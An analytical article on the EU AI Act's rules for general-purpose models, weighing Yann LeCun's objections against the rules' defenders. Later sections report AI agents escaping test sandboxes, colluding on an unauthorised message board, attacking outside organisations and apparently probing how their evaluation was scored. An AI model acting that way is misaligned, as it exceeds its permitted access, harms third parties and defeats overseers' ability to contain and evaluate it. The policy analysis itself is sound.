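# Yann LeCun's criticism of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

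## What does the EU AI Act require of those who make general-purpose models?

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs in Paris. Since 2021 he has argued that EU law should regulate the uses of AI but not research, development or open models. The EU AI Act regulates uses, but it also puts duties on the companies that make the large models that many different products run on, and LeCun objects to those duties.

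### Models, systems and providers

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. When EU negotiators took up the term in 2023, a standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which can draft a contract or correct a computer program without separate training for either. The final Act instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which means roughly the same thing. It defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many kinds of product. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, reproduces this definition in *Article 55*, part of its online edition of the Act.

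Google's Gemini models fit that description, as does the GPT model inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself is strictly an "AI system" under the Act, though press reports tend to list it among the models, as The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) did. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its answers to companies' questions that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

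The Act defines general-purpose models without a numerical threshold, and the Commission added one in guidelines of July 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Google, for example, is the provider of Gemini. A person or company can be a provider without charging money, as the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* states, and without having an office in Europe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if it is offered as a download, through a cloud service, or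 through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model.

A downstream developer is a company that builds a product on someone else's model, as the language-learning company Duolingo did in 2023 when it built tutoring features on GPT-4. Downstream developers often train the model a little further for their own purpose. Under its guidelines, the Commission treats them as providers of a new model, as a rule of thumb, only if this training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

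An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, even if the licence restricts how they use it. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is an example.

### How the law came to cover models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control, and required disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes. It had no category for models without a particular purpose. The company that made the language model inside a recruitment tool would therefore have had no duties of its own, though the tool's seller would have had many.

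National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, were the first to address that gap. In May 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a text that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that might be put to a high-risk use. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the arrival of general-purpose models in the law to the rapid spread of generative AI. That spread explains the later stages better than it explains the French text, which came half a year before ChatGPT.

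The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its version would have required providers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were eventually used, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation and register the models in an EU database. It made no exception for models under free and open-source licences.

Parliament and Council reached a deal in December 2023, weeks after France, Germany and Italy had publicly opposed binding rules for foundation models. The negotiators replaced Parliament's single list of duties with two tiers, a light one for all general-purpose models and a heavier one for the most capable. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

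### What every provider owes

The lower tier consists mainly of paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 53*, part of the Commission's own online edition of the Act, lists four duties:

- Providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and what their evaluations found. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see it, and so can national authorities.
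- They must give downstream developers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may still protect trade secrets.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they have to detect and respect the notices by which rights holders opt out of text and data mining.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

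The second duty exists because of the problem in the 2021 draft, where the seller of the recruitment tool cannot vouch for a product whose main component it cannot inspect. The third and fourth duties matter most to authors and publishers. None of the duties requires a provider to show that its model is safe, and neither tier requires approval before release.

### The upper tier

Makers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

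Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models fall on both sides of the threshold for the upper tier. A standard approximation for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 7 × 10^23 operations, which is enough to make it a general-purpose model but less than a tenth of the threshold for the upper tier. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

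Compute is only a proxy for capability, so a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. A European Commission question-and-answer paper lists the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

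Article 55 then adds four duties to those of the lower tier. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

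Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

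The second duty requires providers of the largest models to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. This bears directly on LeCun's position, because it means that the Act's rules for these models cover development as well as products and their uses.

### What the Act leaves out

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the duties to draw up technical documentation and to give information to downstream developers, on two conditions. The licence must be free and open-source, which under the Act means that it allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution". The provider must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. A model that anyone can download under a more restrictive licence does not meet the first condition.

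Providers who qualify for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must meet the requirements of both tiers, however permissive the licence.

Several clauses of the Act exclude research. One exempts any AI system or model developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. According to the explanatory recital, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, other AI systems remain under the Act even if researchers use them. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, contains the current form of that clause. The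 definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how, and much of Article 53 is nearly as general. The Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

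Signing the Code is voluntary. Until the EU has formal technical standards, a signatory can point to the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Meta refused to sign, but most providers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the Commission.

### Amendment and enforcement in 2026

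In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation postpones the duties for high-risk systems, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, and simplifies documentation for smaller companies. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, found that it neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's edition of the Act, which flags amended passages, shows no change to Article 51 or Article 53. Lawmakers thus delayed a large part of the rules on uses but kept the rules on models on schedule, which is the reverse of what LeCun has asked for.

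Enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026. Providers had duties before then, but the Commission could not punish a breach. It can now demand documents, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also request access to a model for its own evaluations, including access to source code, according to a European Commission regulation on procedure. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers as a fallback.

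The AI Office soon used these powers. On 24 August it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, writes Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

The first serious test of these rules involves two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. By late November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026)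 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter describes an open letter from campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing proceedings and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Any case would have to overcome the Act's research exclusion. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-outs could count as a failure of risk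 assessment during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act applies, because both incidents happened during tests.

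## What is LeCun's argument, and how did defenders of the rules answer it?

LeCun has argued against the EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly in interviews, open letters and posts on X. His main claims are that law should regulate how people use AI, not the technology itself, that duties on models protect established firms from competitors, and that current models are not dangerous enough to justify such duties.

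### His statements since 2021

In June 2021, two months after the Commission published its draft, LeCun said he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology" (Barthelemy, 2021, *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*). For instance, he wanted very strict rules against identifying passers-by from their faces, but defended face recognition in countries where people have no simple way to prove who they are. He also warned that Europe could fall behind if the law slowed its researchers. Since the draft dealt only with uses, he was objecting at that point to how strict the rules might be.

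In June 2023 Parliament adopted its version of the Act, which set duties for every foundation model. That week, LeCun called it a mistake to keep AI research "under lock and key", according to Fortune (2023). On 30 June he and more than 150 others, most of them executives of European companies such as Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter to the EU institutions, *Artificial Intelligence*. They predicted that Parliament's text would burden developers with "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and drive companies and investors out of Europe.

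The signatories still supported some rules for models. They wrote that a duty of care in model development, labelling of AI-generated content and safety testing before new models are introduced "must be enforced". They objected to fixing detailed obligations in the statute, and wanted the law to state broad principles that a dedicated EU body of experts would apply in dialogue with industry. The final Act, with its general duties, its AI Office and its Code of Practice, came fairly close to that design. For models below the upper tier, it requires less than the letter called for, since providers need only document the tests they ran. The letter is hard to reconcile with the position LeCun took before and after it, because requiring safety tests before release regulates the technology itself, regardless of how anyone later uses it.

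Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the Act, answered the same day. Mukherjee (2023) reported for Reuters that he was convinced the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest in this topic". He said their suggestions were already in the draft. In *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, Krempl and Hahn quote him describing a "light regulatory regime" that required transparency and "nothing else". That description was incomplete, because Parliament's text also required providers to reduce foreseeable risks.

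LeCun kept up his criticism after the Act passed. In May 2024, the week the Council gave its final approval, he told CNN that some of its clauses "do regulate research and development" and that he didn't think this was a good idea. In September 2024 he signed another open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, which was mainly about data protection law. In November 2025 he objected to a call for regulation in the United States, which Senator Chris Murphy had made after Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a largely automated spying campaign. LeCun replied on X that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy and using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

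At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, LeCun attacked a US ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's most advanced models and compared it to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He also called closed models such as Anthropic's a mistake and praised Chinese developers for releasing theirs openly.

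LeCun's latest appeal to the EU is about money as much as law. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, names him among the signatories of a letter calling for a dedicated AI budget from 2028 to 2034 and a "28th regime", a single set of company rules alongside the 27 national ones. The letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), lists five priorities. The first is "Simplification over Suffocation", and the other four concern growth, investment, institutions for talent, and strategy. The letter thus presents regulation as one of several reasons Europe lags.

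### Should the law govern models, or only their uses?

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French model developer Mistral AI, argued for regulating uses in a November 2023 statement (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He noted that people can write malware in the C programming language, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language. Mensch saw language models as a more abstract way of programming computers, and thought that lawmakers could not regulate "an engine devoid of usage". LeCun shared Mistral's position on X with the summary that the EU should regulate products and not technology.

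Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, defended the rules, as did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* quotes two open letters that they signed with others that autumn. They mainly argued that only the provider knows a model's training data, safeguard design and likely weaknesses, so no one further down the chain can deal with a severe risk if the provider doesn't. They also argued that the rules would be narrow, covering by their count fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million, compared with thousands of European businesses that would build on the models.

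In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, a Le Monde article with eleven co-signatories, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) argued, contrary to LeCun, that regulating foundation models would help European companies. If the law covered only uses, they wrote, European companies that build products on these models would be liable for faults they did not cause, while the mostly foreign makers of the models would escape liability. They also thought compliance would serve as a mark of trust and help European model developers sell abroad.

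Mensch's comparison holds for many of the harms the Act addresses. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, for example, depends a good deal on how an employer sets it up, and the employer or the tool's seller can test for that. The comparison fails for abilities that come with the model. A C compiler contains no knowledge of how to break into a bank, so anyone who wants to use it for that must supply the knowledge. A language model may have learned it in training, which makes it available to every user. A company that builds a tutoring app on such a model can block some requests in its own app, but it can't change what the model can do for other customers. With an open-weight model there may be no intermediary, because the person who downloads it may also be the one who misuses it. A law that covers only uses can punish that person afterwards but can't impose duties on the developer beforehand.

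### The revolt of November 2023

This disagreement nearly stopped the Act from passing. Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules only for "high-impact" foundation models. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy rejected it, and the talks stalled (Bareis, 2023). Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper. The paper located the risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, which is LeCun's position almost word for word. The governments proposed a code of conduct under which developers would publish technical data sheets on their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches.

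National champions were a major factor. Germany's government backed the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, and France had Mistral. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, writes that Cédric O led Mistral's lobbying. O had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022 and was one of the three organisers of the open letter in June 2023. The letter lists him only by his former office and doesn't mention his role at Mistral, whose three founders also signed. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly attacked O for lobbying on his old portfolio. LeCun called the accusations "ignominious" and recommended O's reply.

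Axel Voss, a German conservative who worked on the Act in Parliament, rejected the joint paper. He argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for downstream companies, and that Parliament was asking for exactly that. If Voss was right, the main disagreement was over whether developers' obligations should be legally enforceable, more than over what those obligations should be.

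The deal of December 2023 still kept binding rules. Macron complained within days that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, replied in the Financial Times that the Act would give companies legal certainty and would help innovation and research rather than harm them. Other critics thought the deal too weak. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, argued that the Act should have required adversarial testing of all foundation models. The signatories of the June letter also differed in their views. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who had signed it alongside LeCun, called the agreement "extremely important" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), though he criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

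### Was the regulation of models "added late"?

LeCun first reacted favourably to the deal. On X, he congratulated the French, German and Italian governments for "not giving up on open source models" and quoted a Washington Post report that the law gave such models broad exemptions. The final text, which limited these exemptions, did not yet exist, so he was welcoming them as the press had described them.

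In another post that month, LeCun wrote that the matter was "not over yet". He argued that regulating foundation models was a bad idea that had been "added late in the text", and that Macron's government had been right to fight it. Marcus called this a flagrant lie. In *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, he pointed out that the idea had come from the French government in May 2022.

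The dates support Marcus on the main point. The political deal came 32 months after the Commission's draft, and the French text appeared in the thirteenth month. LeCun also left out that the French government, which he praised for fighting the idea, had introduced an early version of it. But the French text still tied its requirements to high-risk uses. Duties on foundation models as such came only with Parliament's version, six months before the deal. If LeCun meant those duties, "late" is fair, though they were publicly disputed for half a year, so they were hardly a last-minute insertion. Marcus showed that the claim was misleading, but not that LeCun knew it was false.

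### Do the rules protect the incumbents?

LeCun's argument about regulatory capture is that a large company can afford the lawyers and paperwork that a law requires, while a start-up or a group of volunteers may give up. Large companies therefore have a reason to ask for regulation, and frightening the public about AI is a way to get it. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports his view that the leading companies have a "superiority complex" because they think that only they can develop AI safely. In another post, which The Decoder also covered, he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, among others, of lobbying under the guise of safety for rules in their own favour.

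OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels only partly fits this argument. Citing an investigation by TIME, Krempl and Hahn report that the company lobbied to reduce its own obligations under the Act, and that Parliament adopted some of its proposed amendments. In May 2023 Altman also threatened to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe if the law proved too hard to comply with, though he soon retracted the threat. So an incumbent did influence the text, but it pushed for lighter rules, which would also have helped smaller developers.

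Defenders of the rules mainly pointed to the tiered approach. Marcus called it the "obvious and correct compromise", because it puts the greatest burden on the largest companies and so addresses the worry about firms like Mistral. This is a good answer to the concern about start-ups, but it works less well against another version of LeCun's argument. In November 2023 he described the dispute as one between open and proprietary AI, with Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Meta and IBM on the open side. On that view, the danger is that makers of closed models use the law to get rid of competitors who give their models away. A threshold based on training compute does not prevent this, since an open-weight model above it loses the open-source exemption. However, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can afford an enormous training run, and in 2023 the obvious example was Meta.

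LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made most of these statements. His 2023 testimony to the US Senate, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, lists both that job and his professorship at New York University. Meta was one of the few companies that the foundation model rules would clearly cover, and its strategy depended on releasing models openly. His current company, AMI Labs, raised about €1 billion in early 2026 and, according to TechCentral.ie, is also committed to open source. It works on "world models", which predict the outcome of actions. If these don't generate language, they may fall outside the Commission's criterion for general-purpose models, which would give him a smaller personal stake in the rules than he had at Meta.

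Supporters of the rules also had interests. Meyer notes that authors, musicians and publishers supported rules on foundation models largely because they wanted to know whose work was in the training data. Tegmark and Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, ran organisations that exist to promote AI governance. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had left Google that May.

### Are current models dangerous enough to justify the duties?

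In June 2023 LeCun compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. That autumn he told the Financial Times that regulating AI was premature because current systems were not capable enough. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* criticised this view for ignoring the disruption AI had already caused. He has not changed his mind since, and in May 2026 he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

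Much of LeCun's argument counters the fear of extinction. The Act's upper tier also covers lesser disasters, such as large cyberattacks, and a model can contribute to these without having human-level intelligence.

The clearest test so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

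LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about such incidents and considers them "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The first claim is hard to reconcile with METR's findings, because nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company. The second may well be right. But if the cause was bad engineering at the developer, before there was any product or customer, a law on uses would not have covered it. LeCun's diagnosis thus supports some kind of duty on developers, whether or not the AI Act as written covers such tests, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises.

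OpenAI's models are closed, and LeCun cares most about open ones. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after removing material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. These scores don't measure how much damage the model could do, but Moonshot's decision shows that a leading developer of open models thought the risk real enough to give up some performance. It also supports Bengio and Hinton's point about who can act, since a downstream company could not have removed that material from the training data, although the modest drop suggests that the method has limits.

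The evidence on biology is more favourable to LeCun. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. However, the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial cannot settle how much late-2026 models would help a novice or someone with training.

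His premise was therefore easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, at least for cyberattacks. EU officials defend the Act as a law that forces companies to assess and mitigate risks under threat of fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). That defence doesn't require proof that a given model is dangerous, because the purpose of the required evaluation is to find out. The signatories of the June 2023 letter wrote that "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI, and gave this as a reason to keep the law general. But it is equally a reason to make developers test their models, which the signatories accepted in the same letter.

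## Does the Act restrict open research in practice?

LeCun told CNN in May 2024 that some of the Act's clauses regulate research and development. Whether they do depends mainly on whether a team has released its model and how much computation it used for training.

### One model, from training to product

Suppose a university in the EU trains a language model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. The researchers describe the model in a paper and upload the weights to Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. A company then builds a customer-service assistant on it.

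The Act requires nothing of researchers while they are training a model, because its research exclusion covers work done before a model reaches the market. Copyright and data protection law still apply. Publishing a paper about the model also creates no obligations under the Act, since a description of a model is neither a model nor a system.

A university that uploads its model's weights probably becomes subject to the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and treat the uploader, not the platform, as the provider. A chatbot demo on the project's website would have the same effect. The university must then have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The open-source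 exemption frees it from the other two duties for models without systemic risk, which are to prepare technical documentation and to give information to downstream developers. Under the same exemption, a university outside the EU would not have to appoint a representative there.

The two remaining duties begin at release, but anyone who hopes to release a model has to do some of the compliance work during the research. Once a model has learned from a text, researchers can't respect the owner's opt-out without retraining the model, and they can't summarise data they kept no record of. EU copyright law lets universities and other research organisations mine texts for scientific research even if the owner has opted out, but it is unclear how far that permission extends when companies go on to use the resulting model.

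The company becomes the provider of an AI system, with duties that depend on the use. For a customer-service assistant, the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Under the one-third rule for further training, the company would become the provider of a new model only after training on about 5 trillion additional tokens, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses millions. Even then, its model duties would cover only its own modification. The university can sell optional support without losing the exemption, but it can't charge for access.

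For a model of this size, then, LeCun's claim is mostly wrong about research and partly right about publication.

### How large a model has to be

The approximation from the first section, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives the tier for models of different sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from the Commission's annex | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Normally not a general-purpose model |
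| The university's model | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | Lower tier |
| A model ten times larger | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Lower tier |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Upper tier |

The Commission first proposed a smaller number for the lower compute threshold, based partly on models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained. It then dropped these examples as "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope" and raised the threshold to 10^23 floating-point operations.

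The upper threshold of 10^25 operations leaves less room than the table suggests. A model with 70 billion parameters crosses it at about 24 trillion training tokens. The Commission's annex includes small models trained on 36 trillion tokens, and training the 70-billion-parameter model on that many would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Computation used to generate private training data also counts towards the total.

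For models above the upper compute threshold, LeCun is largely right that the Act regulates development, whatever the model's use. A developer that plans to release such a model must estimate the computation before the main training run starts and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission treats the start of that run as the start of the model's "lifecycle", and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

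Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that a model they never release may still fall under the Act. In the Commission's view, a company that only uses a model internally still places it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A recital excludes models used purely for research, so a laboratory could in principle train and study a very large model without having any obligations under the Act. But few organisations other than companies with products to sell can afford to train one.

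### Is publishing a model part of research?

The strongest legal argument that the Act burdens ordinary researchers comes from *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a position paper by Wernick and Meding (2025) of the University of Tübingen. They argue that the Act's drafters overlooked how machine learning researchers publish. Large conferences such as NeurIPS encourage researchers to release code and models with their papers so that others can check and extend the work.

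Wernick and Meding's argument depends on the wording of the clause on scientific research, which excludes from the Act models "developed and put into service" solely for that purpose. Putting a model into service means using it for the first time or supplying it directly to a user. Uploading it to a public site looks more like placing it on the market, which the clause doesn't mention. The other clause, on research before release, stops applying once a model is placed on the market. Wernick and Meding doubt that publication would count as part of research. They cite a dictionary that defines research as systematic investigation, which a team can complete without uploading anything.

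A collection of face photographs may support a practice the Act bans, experiments on hiring or education may produce a system it classes as high-risk, and an open language model such as Bloom or Falcon may count as a general-purpose model.

Defenders of the Act think it restricts research less. Wernick and Meding quote a Commission statement that the Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a product is marketed, and the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero's view that it is "largely not applicable to research activities". The Commission's statement doesn't really answer their question, which is about what happens at publication. A better answer is that the Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if free of charge. Under the EU's general guide to product law, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors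 such as the regularity of supply and the supplier's intention. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists doesn't count as commercial.

Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial" must be read broadly because the Act also protects fundamental rights and names public authorities among possible providers. A narrow reading would let public bodies escape rules written partly for them. This argument is reasonable for a police force or a benefits office, but less convincing for a university that uploads weights once and earns nothing from them. It also fits poorly with the Commission's decision to drop non-commercial research models from its examples. Under the guidelines, the listed ways to enter the market require case-by-case assessment. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and no court has ruled on the point. The university in the example probably has to provide its two documents, though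 a good lawyer could argue that it doesn't.

The position paper supports LeCun less than its title suggests. The heavy burdens it describes, such as risk management and data governance throughout a system's life, apply to high-risk systems. Those rules govern uses, which is the kind of regulation LeCun wants. They also don't start until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

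Wernick and Meding call research organisations "an unlikely enforcement priority", but fear that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing. They estimate a more than 50 percent chance that the Act influences research. They base this on the GDPR, which complicated medical research only gradually, as people came to understand it. In their forecast, "influences" could mean anything from filling in an extra form to abandoning a release.

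They want the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation to clarify when academic publication triggers duties, how models differ from systems, and whether a disclaimer or licence can limit a published model to research. They also want universities to get the same relief as small companies where the Act does apply. Until then, they suggest that researchers publish only weights rather than a running system, or state clearly that the release is for research.

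Neither suggestion works well for the 7-billion-parameter model. Publishing only weights may avoid the rules for high-risk systems, but the Act regulates general-purpose models themselves. And if the university writes "research only" into the licence, it loses the open-source exemption, as Wernick and Meding acknowledge. It would then have to meet all four lower-tier duties, unless it can show that it is outside the Act. So a university that tries to prevent commercial use of its model could face more paperwork than one that lets anybody use it. This seems to be the clearest case of the Act fitting research badly.

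Medical researchers have a related problem with the words "sole purpose". Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) discuss several cases in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*. A university that builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory is exempt. If it buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it in the same way, the exemption doesn't cover it, because the company didn't develop the system for research. If a hospital starts building a diagnostic tool but later decides to use it only for research, the answer is unclear. Many projects are mixed in this way, since public funders often require an industrial partner.

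In a December 2025 notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised to prioritize guidance on the research exclusion. A year later, no such guidance seems to have appeared. The notice singles out medicines and medical devices, so the guidance may not settle the question about conference papers.

### When is an open model open enough?

Below the upper tier, providers of free and open-source models have two duties instead of four. The European Commission allows the licence for such a model to require credit to the original developer, require that the same terms be passed on, and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. The licence may not ban commercial use, limit the number of users or require a separate licence for particular uses. A model also doesn't qualify if its provider charges for access or, in most cases, collects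 users' personal data in return for it.

Meta describes Llama as open source, but the licence for Llama 3.1 fails this test. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes almost the same condition: "requiring additional licensing if monthly active users exceed a certain number". One such term is enough to disqualify the licence, even though Meta's rule that products must display "Built with Llama" might pass as attribution and parts of its acceptable use policy might pass as safety terms. The licences for Meta's multimodal models, which exclude the EU, are even further from the Commission's definition.

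For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the licence means Meta will owe all four lower-tier duties by August 2027 instead of two. The licence makes no difference for the 405-billion-parameter version, which is in the upper tier. Meta loses the exemption for all users because of the clause on user numbers, which it could remove. This may seem harsh, since the clause affects only a handful of Meta's largest competitors and no university. But the Commission's rationale for the exemption is that freely reusable models contribute to research and innovation, and a model whose licence shuts out selected competitors contributes less.

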